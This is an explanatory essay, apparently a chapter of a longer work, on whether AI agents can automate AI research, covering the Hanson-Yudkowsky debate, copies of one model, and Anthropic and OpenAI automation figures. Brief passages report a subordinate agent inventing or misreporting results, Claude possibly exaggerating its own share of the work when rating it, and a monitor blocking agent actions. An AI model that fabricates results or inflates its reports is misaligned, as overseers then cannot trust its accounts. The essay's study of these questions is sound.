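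Smaller tests could save more computing power. Whitfill and Wu include a number, *x*, for how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still learn what they need. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, *x* is 1,000 and the same computers can run 1,000 times as many useful tests. But in their model, a constant *x*, however large, has no effect on whether an explosion happens. To change that, machines would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests, which would be difficult with designs whose benefits depend on size.

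Small tests may be well suited to improving training data. In September 2026, AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author published *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment in which they trained small models on combinations of public data collections and training methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over this period, while better methods made it only 3.7 times more efficient. They cite a comment by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that automated researchers could make this kind of progress simply by training models on different data and comparing them.

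But tests of data on small models can also mislead. Patel and his co-author think small models benefit more from carefully selected data, because large ones have room to learn from almost everything. In their tests, a large, varied collection called the Pile did worse than OpenWebText, a much smaller set of pages that Reddit users had recommended, but they expect the Pile to do better with larger models. Data about how people do their jobs may also take years to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that this delay would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

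Machines might also look for designs that get more out of a fixed amount of computing power. Epoch AI's author suspects that these are hard to find, or people would have found them already, but doesn't think the shortage of computing power rules out an explosion. People may not have looked very hard, however. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more computing power each year. If their computing power stayed fixed, they might look for different methods and find them.

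A theory that predicts what a large model will do is the most effective way to reduce the number of experiments. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted how well GPT-4 would learn to predict text, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. This shows that extrapolation can work over a long range once designers have settled on a method. A new type of network may follow a different curve, and designers have to train several models of different sizes to find out. DeepMind's researchers trained more than 400 models to find the rule that replaced Kaplan's. Even a machine much better at theory might therefore need many experiments before it had a theory it could trust.

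## Knowledge held by communities and institutions

DeepMind's researchers corrected a mistake made at OpenAI when they replaced Kaplan's rule. Kaplan's team had lowered the learning rate on the same schedule regardless of how long a model trained. The DeepMind researchers, a rival group with different habits, varied the schedule and found that it mattered. Corrections like this come from across the field, and no single researcher or company makes them all.

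This raises an objection to Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses "any man however clever", because large groups of people, not individuals, design modern AI systems. A machine could be better at this work than any individual but worse than the group, just as the best footballer in the world, playing alone, would lose to an ordinary team. Good concludes that the machine could design a better machine than humans can, but in that case his conclusion would not follow.

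The inference holds if the machine is defined as surpassing groups of people rather than individuals. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes artificial superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Such a machine would be better at design than the groups that built it, but it would also be much harder to build than one that only outdoes each of their members.

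### What one model draws on

Meta published an unusually detailed account of its language model Llama 3.1 in 2024. The largest version was then among the most capable models in the world. Several hundred people at Meta worked on it, and they relied on many people elsewhere.

| Input | What Meta used | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | The transformer | Google |
| Published research | The optimizer, AdamW | University of Freiburg |
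| Published research | A method of marking the order of words | A company in Shenzhen |
| Software | PyTorch, a library for building networks | Meta at first, later many companies and volunteers |
| Software | Most of the list of word parts the model reads | OpenAI |
| Chips | Up to 16,000 processors | Nvidia designs them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with Dutch machines |
| Data | About 15.6 trillion words and word parts | Mostly people who wrote for the web |
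| Reviewers | Judgements about which of two answers is better | People paid to compare and edit answers |

The list could go on almost indefinitely, since the Dutch company ASML buys the mirrors for its chip-making machines from the German firm Zeiss, which has its own suppliers.

But a machine that designs intelligent systems wouldn't need to possess all this knowledge. Meta's researchers don't know how to polish a mirror for ASML, and they don't have to, because they can buy the finished chip. They can read the paper on AdamW or just load the code. A machine with money and an internet connection could do the same. However, it couldn't buy next year's research ready-made or find it in an archive. The hardest part of the objection is whether a machine could get ahead of everyone without this continuing supply of improvements from other people.

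### Many small contributions

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on a shared blog in 2008 and on stage in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts and a transcript of the live debate. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to make tools that improve its other tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work.

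The nearest real example Hanson knew was the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team had the right idea years before almost anyone else, yet it did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

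Hanson thought AI would progress in the same way. He distinguished a mind's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many smaller pieces it accumulates. If most improvement comes from content, and developers share standards and copy one another, the whole AI industry might grow very quickly without any one project leaving the others behind. A lone project would need many powerful architectural insights in quick succession to win. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it about a millionfold, but Hanson considered even that nowhere near enough for an obscure project to overtake the world.

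Hanson had made a related point in *Two draft papers*, a June 2006 message to a mailing list. He observed that a person can share ideas inside her own head far more easily than with anyone else. Yet most innovation still comes from ideas that people share, because one person produces so little compared with the whole economy. An AI that was only modestly better at sharing ideas internally would be in the same position.

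Yudkowsky replied that Hanson treated researchers as black boxes that might become cheaper and more numerous but never better. He pointed out that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person. In the live debate he compared intelligence to a car, which has a definite design that produces a definite result, while Hanson compared it to New York, which is great because of thousands of small things.

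Hanson answered the chimpanzee argument by attributing human success mainly to culture. People had language, free hands and wider ranges, so they could pass on what they learned. Culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of these advantages. This explanation fits the slow start of human technology better than one based on individual brilliance. But the brain still matters, since chimpanzees can't acquire our culture even when people raise them. Under Hanson's account, a better mind might still get much more out of the same shared knowledge.

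### What has happened since

Neither man's picture of AI research has held up completely. In 2011 Yudkowsky said that AI projects mostly rewrote their own code and used little of what others had developed, like species that share genes only among themselves. Llama 3.1 doesn't fit that description, and neither does Karpathy's agent, which used ideas from a public project.

Hanson underestimated architecture. He wrote in 2011 that it deserved only small credit for recent successes, and he admired Lenat's Cyc. Language models later acquired far more knowledge than Cyc by training on text, with the help of a new architecture. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that he was interested in seeing examples of large, lumpy innovations. The transformer is a good candidate, since Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain in efficiency to it and the scaling rule that replaced Kaplan's.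 Genewein and colleagues instead attribute the gains largely to many incremental changes. Model size may explain part of the disagreement, since the transformer's estimated benefit is much greater for large models.

Even if Gundlach and colleagues are right, a big insight doesn't necessarily give one group a lasting lead. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models. Companies now publish less about their best models, which makes such a lead easier to keep. But this commercial secrecy could change without AI becoming any easier or harder to design.

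### Civilisations and networks

Hanson's argument is about where improvements usually come from. Vinding makes the stronger claim that the power to design advanced machines belongs to a civilisation, even though it seems to belong to the people credited with the design. Nobody could make a computer alone from raw materials, and even the best engineer at Nvidia could not make a pocket calculator without mines, power stations and suppliers.

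This is true, but it doesn't show that the people in the civilisation are irreplaceable. Suppose a machine takes over one engineer's job and does it as well as she did. The mines and suppliers are still there, so the civilisation can design as much as before. If machines then replace her colleagues one at a time in the same way, machines will eventually do all the design work, and the civilisation will have lost none of its capacity to design.

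The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, another commentator on Chalmers's paper, rejected the idea of a superintelligence that develops like a brain in a vat, because he thought intelligence depends on rich, continuous interaction with the outside world. He argued that superhuman intelligence could emerge only as a distributed, self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the Global Brain.

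His argument supports the need for a network and for contact with the world more strongly than the need for people. A thousand AI agents that run experiments, read the results and exchange messages also form a network, and their failed training runs put them in contact with the part of the world that matters to AI design. To show that the network must include people, someone would have to identify a contribution only a person can make.

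### Learning by living in a society

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins, who studied the laser laboratories, separated the bodily side of a skill from its social side, using the example of riding a bicycle. Balancing is hard to explain, but the physics is known and engineers can build a machine that does it. Riding in traffic also depends on conventions that differ between countries and change over time, such as what it means when a driver catches your eye at a junction. Collins argued that such "collective" tacit knowledge belongs to the society, that people acquire it by living there, and that nobody knows how to build a machine that can do the same.

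AI researchers share informal knowledge about their field. They know which laboratories' results usually hold up, which benchmarks serious researchers no longer trust, and that "competitive performance" in a paper may mean slightly worse performance. Much of this knowledge is gossip, and some of it is out of date within a year.

But Collins himself spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves and learned to talk about the subject without being able to do the physics. In a test he reported in 2006, he and a physicist each answered questions about the field, and nine researchers tried to identify the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins. He calls this ability interactional expertise and thinks people can acquire it through conversation alone. If talking to physicists is enough to learn which results they trust, a machine that reads and writes may be able to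 learn this too.

But Collins took part in the conversations, and the physicists corrected him when he got something wrong, whereas a language model is trained mostly on what people wrote to one another. In 2018 Collins predicted that no computer would be fluent in a natural language and have fully human-like intelligence unless it was embedded in normal human society. Models that write fluently after training on text are some evidence against this prediction, though he could fairly reply that it also required human-like intelligence and that the text came from a society.

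A community of machine researchers might not need to master human conventions, since it would develop its own. It would still have to know whose results to trust, but it could learn this by recording whose results held up. Human conventions matter most while people and machines do research together.

### Inheriting the written record

Yudkowsky never claimed that a machine would start from nothing, but he wrote in 2008 that a small group of programmer-teachers, "and later a huge pool of e-data", would be enough. Hanson replied in the live debate that a machine in a basement starts far behind the rest of the world and will stay behind unless it can somehow inherit what people know.

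Language models have shown that a machine can learn much of the knowledge that communities and institutions hold. At 250 words a minute, a person would need roughly 90,000 years to read the text that Meta used for Llama 3.1. Yudkowsky was right about where the knowledge would come from, but he also expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a human, and these models need far more. The text leaves some knowledge out, but the earlier evidence on research taste suggests that models can recover some of it from records of past experiments.

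Yudkowsky also accepted that knowledge alone isn't enough. He thought that if someone sent a modern computer back to 1950, even the Soviet Union could not use it to take over the world, because the computing industry relies on a supply chain of chip factories. He expected the decisive change to come when a system had "swallowed" its supply chain, meaning it could do everything its suppliers do. His example was a future factory that could build almost anything, including another factory. He thought an AI could take over its own design chain much earlier, once it could write its own textbooks on AI theory. Such an AI might redesign its software without help, but it would still depend on suppliers in Taiwan for its chips.

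### A thousand copies of one researcher

A machine's owners can also turn it into a community by copying it. If a company had a talented researcher called Ava and a device that duplicates people, it could make a thousand copies of her or hire a thousand other engineers. The copies would bring no new ideas or training at first, but they could retrain and come up with new ideas, and each would be as able as Ava. Good engineers are limited in number, so each group the company hired would probably be a little weaker than the last. But a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots, and nobody in it would disagree with her.

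The answer depends on the kind of work. If the company has a thousand well-specified experiments to program and debug, a thousand Avas could do them about as well as a thousand different, equally skilled people, given enough computers. The copies would even have an advantage, since they would understand one another's code.

New ideas are different, because copies of Ava all have the same blind spot. Suppose an average engineer has a 5 per cent chance of thinking of the solution to a problem. If a hundred engineers think independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4 per cent. Ava also succeeds 5 per cent of the time on average, but she never solves the half of all problems that fall in her blind spot, and has a 10 per cent chance with each of the rest. A hundred Avas will solve nearly all of the rest and none in the blind spot, so their chance of solving a problem is about 50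 per cent, and a million Avas would do no better.

Judging ideas has a similar problem. If *n* people estimate how good an idea is, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. A thousand judges are therefore only as accurate as about ten independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and about two if it is 0.5. A thousand copies of Kaplan's team might all have kept the same learning rate schedule, despite having a thousand chances to notice the problem with it.

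Current AI systems are in some ways worse off than the Avas. The human copies would begin to differ as soon as they had different experiences, and after five years one might be an expert on chips and another on training data. Copies of a language model have the same fixed connections, so they differ only in their instructions, their notes and the randomness in their answers. Developers can train the copies separately on different material, but they must pay for that training and no longer get a thousand identical researchers for the cost of training one.

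### What groups of AI agents have done so far

Experiments confirm that repetition is a problem. In the earlier study by Si and colleagues, the agent generated 4,000 research ideas on each topic, but only about 5 per cent remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. Those roughly 200 ideas are still more than most research groups have in a year, but each new one took more and more attempts to find.

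Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers were variations on time as a river, and a smaller group of answers called it a weaver. In the same year, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen randomly among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

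Findings about metaphors may not apply to research proposals, multiple-choice questions leave little room for originality, and all of these models are now old. But the results are a reason to doubt that a developer can get the benefits of a varied community simply by running more models, or by buying them from several suppliers that trained on much the same text.

Groups of agents can still outperform a single agent. In another 2025 study, Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team under matched computing budgets. On a financial analysis task that the agents could divide into independent parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than one agent. AI research contains both kinds of work, since a team can run a hundred experiments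 at once but must understand the results before choosing the next hundred.

This fits the assessment by Genewein and colleagues, who think that today's groups of AI agents often gain from working in parallel and that their specialisation is often superficial, sometimes no more than a different prompt. They argue that much of the benefit of human organisations comes from a diversity that identical members can't provide, and they consider it an open question whether copies of one model can achieve anything similar. They also think that an organisation of AI agents might need fewer layers of management than any human organisation, because an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. Copies with a common goal would have less reason to keep secrets from each other than the competing laboratories that Collins studied.

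Such groups may therefore have the enormous advantage in internal sharing that Hanson demands, but lack the variety that makes sharing worthwhile. Researchers can try to preserve variety by keeping an archive of agents, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. But even with an archive, the system may not explore approaches that none of its agents would propose.

### One machine or many

The objection mixes two questions, whether machines can do the work of designing AI and whether one machine can do it alone. In 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Hanson argued that they would not, but he expected machines to acquire most of our mental abilities eventually, and he accepted that the world economy might then grow very fast. He could therefore accept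 the design premise and still reject the idea that a single machine in a basement could do the work alone.

Good's intelligence explosion could begin with a community of machines that can design a better community of machines, even if no member could design anything alone. The design knowledge could then be abstracted from the people who hold it, but the system that took it over would resemble a research field more than a single researcher. Its builders would have to reproduce the field's disagreements and ways of catching mistakes as well as its skills.

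A system that works without people can still depend on outside help. AIDE² ran for days with nobody intervening, but it relied on other companies' language models and on tasks that people had written.

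## How much of the whole task machines now do

Inside the companies that build the largest models, people still choose the goals and judge the results, but AI agents write most of the code and run many of the experiments. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on this in 2026. Independent researchers also tested whether agents given a research question could complete the project on their own. The results seem contradictory, largely because some measure code, some tasks and others finished research.

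### The work that Claude leads

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, describes its main levels:

- AL0: AI plays no part.
- AL3, "collaborates": AI does large pieces of the work under close human direction.
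- AL4, "leads": AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI works with no human involvement.

In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at AL5 would have to identify a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. At AL4 a person still writes the prompt, so somebody has already decided the task is worth doing.

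The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic built the index:

1. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages.
2. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how people had done the tasks and how much AI had contributed.
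4. A separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

Anthropic's own models therefore both investigated the work and rated it. The 26 per cent is too high if Claude tends to exaggerate its part in the work, though Claude could also understate it. A constant bias is less likely to explain the rise since February. But a small improvement in ability can move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time, and in August at least 64 per cent of the work was still in the category just below "leads".

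The percentage can also rise without people doing any less. Suppose a team does 100 tasks, and agents then take on 35 more that nobody would have had time for. The agents now lead 26 per cent of the team's work, but people still do everything they did before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a real example, describing how staff use Claude for clean-up work they had long put off. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work.

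### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system or train a larger version of it.

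By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. Until June, they had run for fewer hours in total than people had worked. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, but not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends four hours on approaches that all fail still adds half a workday to the total.

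OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, somebody had to intervene at least once. An intervention may be a single remark, and a human intern would probably need several in a day. Still, the agents needed more steering on more complex tasks, so they probably need even more on the multi-day tasks that OpenAI's definition includes.

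Agents now also give researchers some of the help they used to get from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for people whose experiments had broken, and attendance fell during 2026 until one team stopped holding them. Such advice is part of the social knowledge that supposedly makes the work hard to separate from a community. The agents evidently have enough of this knowledge to fix many everyday problems, such as crashed jobs, but judging which results to trust takes much more.

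### Four figures for one company

Anthropic has published several measures of how much Claude helps its staff, and the gains are smaller on the measures that track research progress more directly.

| What Anthropic measured | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | May 2026 | More than 80% |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | April to June 2026 | 8 times as much |
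| Researchers' estimates of their own output, compared with having no AI | March 2026 | About 4 times as much |
| Speed of AI research, compared with having no AI | August 2026 | Significantly faster, but not twice as fast |

The code figure covers lines merged into Anthropic's production code, so it leaves out most quick scripts and experiments. With those included, the company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90 per cent or more. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits.

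The share of code that AI writes can't be converted into a gain in speed. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* makes this point and adds that the share depends on what counts as code, for example whether to include commands that someone runs once and throws away. An engineer who used to write 100 lines in an afternoon may now spend the same afternoon explaining them to Claude and checking the result. Claude's share would have risen from zero to 100 per cent without saving the engineer any time. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

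The fourfold estimate is the median answer from a poll of 130 research staff, who compared their work using Claude Mythos Preview with similar work without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had criticised how Anthropic's February risk report used an earlier staff survey. It objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. But METR also said that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

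The lowest estimate comes from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it had doubled the speed. This is compatible with the other three figures, since research needs more than code. This estimate matters most for an intelligence explosion, but it is also the hardest to check, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without Claude.

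OpenAI has a similar difficulty. It ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, but its researchers also gained much more computing power over that period. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up by less than the increase in experiments.

### Reaching a set target

Agents do especially well when someone has already fixed the goal and the test, as people did for AlphaEvolve and autoresearch. For example, Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model, and Claude has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

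Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup depended on how inefficient the code was to begin with, so no company could use the model to train its next one 52 times faster. Google's engineers had already worked hard on the code that trains Gemini, and AlphaEvolve's change to it cut training time by 1 per cent. Anthropic therefore recommends using the exercise to compare models with one another and with people. By that comparison, models improved greatly within a year.

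In another project, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Claude agents had more freedom. They studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Their score was 0 per cent if the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100 per cent if it did as well as it would if trained on correct answers. For example, if the supervisor answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and the strong model could reach 80, a score of 50 per cent would mean 70 correct answers.

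Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, designed all their own experiments and shared their findings, reached 97 per cent. They worked a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a week, and the computing cost roughly $18,000. But the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always measure their progress.

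### From a research question to a paper

Researchers usually have no such score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted to test agents on research without one. They class Anthropic's project among the tests with an automatic score, although the company calls it open-ended.

Some developers had tried peer review instead. In 2025 the company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist to a workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence because conference reviews are unreliable. When the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. AI systems also produce papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many. If each poor paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance,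 a developer who submits 20 has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted, and need not disclose the rejections.

Kirgis and colleagues used what they call shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the same question as researchers who haven't yet published their answer:

1. The authors of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS wrote down a central question from their work without suggesting how to answer it. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it is meant for.
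2. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use of language models, separate credit for graphics processors, and access to the internet. It could hand parts of the work to other agents.
3. Another agent reviewed its drafts in the role of a NeurIPS referee, and it could also consult several AI reviewing services.
4. The original authors graded the finished papers as they would grade a conference submission.

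| Criterion | Personas paper | Data-shift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The authors rejected both papers. They found the experiments poorly justified, the writing very hard to follow and the contributions small. The agents had relied on hand-picked examples or artificial data. One used such data to test several signals inside the model that might reveal a shift in the data, found that none worked well, and argued that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

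The agents handled the engineering much better than expected. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in the software that ran them. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

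The original authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, so the agents could do some of the thinking as well as the engineering. They failed when a first idea hadn't worked and they had to decide whether to test it properly, change it or start again. The agent in the personas project planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and spent the rest of its time on a paper about why they failed.

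Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a finding look stronger. On five occasions a subordinate agent did invent or misreport a result, but the agent in charge noticed each time.

### How far two papers can take us

Two questions are a very small sample, though the same problems also appeared in trial runs and in another run of the data-shift project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That model found a more realistic dataset but spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team also acknowledge that they were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

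The agents had less time and computing power than the original authors, who had worked on their papers for months. But the Opus agents left more than half of their language-model budget unspent, and the reviewers complained about the choice of experiments and data, not the number of experiments. The rules may have mattered more, because the agents had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing. This may have pushed at least one of them towards writing up its failures.

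Newer models might also do better. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't properly test Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. After the trial runs, they did ask it to improve the software around their agents. It made broad changes based on single examples and left the main problems unsolved. AIDE² succeeded at a similar job, but it had a score that showed which changes worked, and nobody had limited its language model in that way.

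Even if the result holds for other questions, it may matter less to AI progress than it seems. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making systems larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at this kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right about how much the transformer and one other change contributed, a research programme that only fixed what broke would miss much of what has made AI progress fast.

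### Choosing the next step

A researcher makes many smaller choices during a project. To test Claude on these, Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions when somebody had taken a wrong turn. Claude was given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session had turned out, judged whether the proposal was better than what the person had done. It rated the proposal better in 51 per cent of cases for Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and in 64 per cent for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

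Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so an alternative had a good chance of looking better. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If both sets are typical, a model that wins 64 per cent of the time on the first set and 20 per cent on the second will beat researchers overall only if the researchers choose badly more than two thirds of the time. Claude might still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher could tell good advice from bad.

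People also seem to make most of the larger choices themselves. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into six phases of AI research (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating) and found that a minimal share of it concerned high-level planning. Measuring by share of text understates the agents' role in planning if plans are shorter than programs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found the same division of labour in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, where people usually decided what to do and Claude usually decided how to do it. Most of those users weren't doing AI research.

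### Judging the results

Machines are better at finding faults in research than at deciding what to do about them. In the shadow evaluations, the AI referee found many of the problems human experts later raised, such as the hand-picked examples, and did not recommend acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications rather than rethinking their approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

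If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train better researchers. But these two papers don't show whether the reviewers can. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times. Testing this would require giving the reviewers good papers as well.

Code is easier to judge, and Anthropic has a Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website, claude.ai, which good engineers had missed. Unlike these bugs, a mistake in an experiment may never cause a failure that anyone notices.

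Claude also judges much of the evidence for its own progress. Anthropic reports that Claude Code succeeded at 76 per cent of its staff's most open-ended tasks in May 2026, a rise of 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model decided which sessions counted as successes, mainly by looking for a clear result that the user hadn't had to correct. Users don't correct mistakes they don't notice, so some of those successes may be failures.

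### What better measurements would count

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures and recommend using several together, because each of them can mislead. Five of them would help with the problems above:

- *Controlled comparisons.* People alone, AI alone, and people working with AI attempt the same research tasks. This would replace staff members' guesses about how much AI helps them with a measured difference.
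- *Researchers' time.* Software records how much of the day researchers spend designing experiments and writing code, and how much they spend instructing agents and checking their work.
- *Important decisions.* Whenever a company approves a large training run or a release, the people responsible record whether AI suggested the options, analysed them or made the recommendation.
- *Defects.* The company takes a sample of AI-written code and analyses, and records how many contain errors, how serious they are, and whether anyone found them before they caused trouble.
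- *Efficiency.* Researchers calculate how much less computing power they need each year to reach the same level of performance.

The record of decisions would show whether machines are starting to choose the questions, which a count of code or tasks can miss. The efficiency measure comes closest to measuring progress, but it can't separate AI's contribution from that of people or better data. Since some methods save more at larger scale, efficiency may also improve simply because a company trains bigger models.

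Chan and colleagues include the number of researchers among their measures, but warn that it may be misleading. If AI does all but one kind of work, the people who do that work become more valuable, and a company may hire more of them until it can automate that work too. Steady hiring would therefore be poor evidence that automation had stalled.

Companies have begun to publish a few figures of the kind Chan and colleagues recommend. Anthropic disclosed in September that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. It also reported that an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 actions by its agents in August. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), none of the measures Anthropic has reported covers whether its staff still understand the work, and Chan and colleagues don't specify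 what level of automation would be too much.

Chan and colleagues also want more tests of work other than software engineering, including generating and choosing research ideas. The shadow evaluations test some of this, but each one needs an unpublished paper and authors willing to spend days on a review. A company can repeat its coding tests for every new model, while Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

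## What follows if some parts of the work resist automation

People still make most of the larger choices at the companies that build the leading models. If that continues, the design premise will be true of only some of the work. How much this holds back AI progress depends on how much time the remaining human work takes and whether researchers can find ways around it.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and machines can do 90 hours of the work 20 times faster. They finish their part in 4.5 hours. With the other 10 hours unchanged, the whole project takes 14.5 hours, which is about 6.9 times faster. Even infinitely fast machines would leave those 10 hours, so the project could never run more than 10 times faster.

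The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers in 1967, and the general rule now carries his name. If *p* is the share of the original time that machines can speed up, and *s* is how many times faster they do that part, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share machines speed up | Overall, if they are 20 times faster | Overall, if they are 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
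|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 20 | 1,000 | none |

Automating the last few per cent of the work matters more as machines get faster. Automating the final 1 per cent hardly helps if machines are 20 times faster than people, but it makes the whole job 11 times faster if they are 1,000 times faster.

The share *p* measures time, not difficulty, so a skill that machines can't learn may hold research back less than a slow experiment does. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 described planning as important but quick. If only people could plan, and planning took 2 per cent of the time, research could still run up to 50 times faster. But if waiting for training runs took half the time and nobody could shorten the wait, research could never run more than twice as fast, even if machines had every skill that researchers have.

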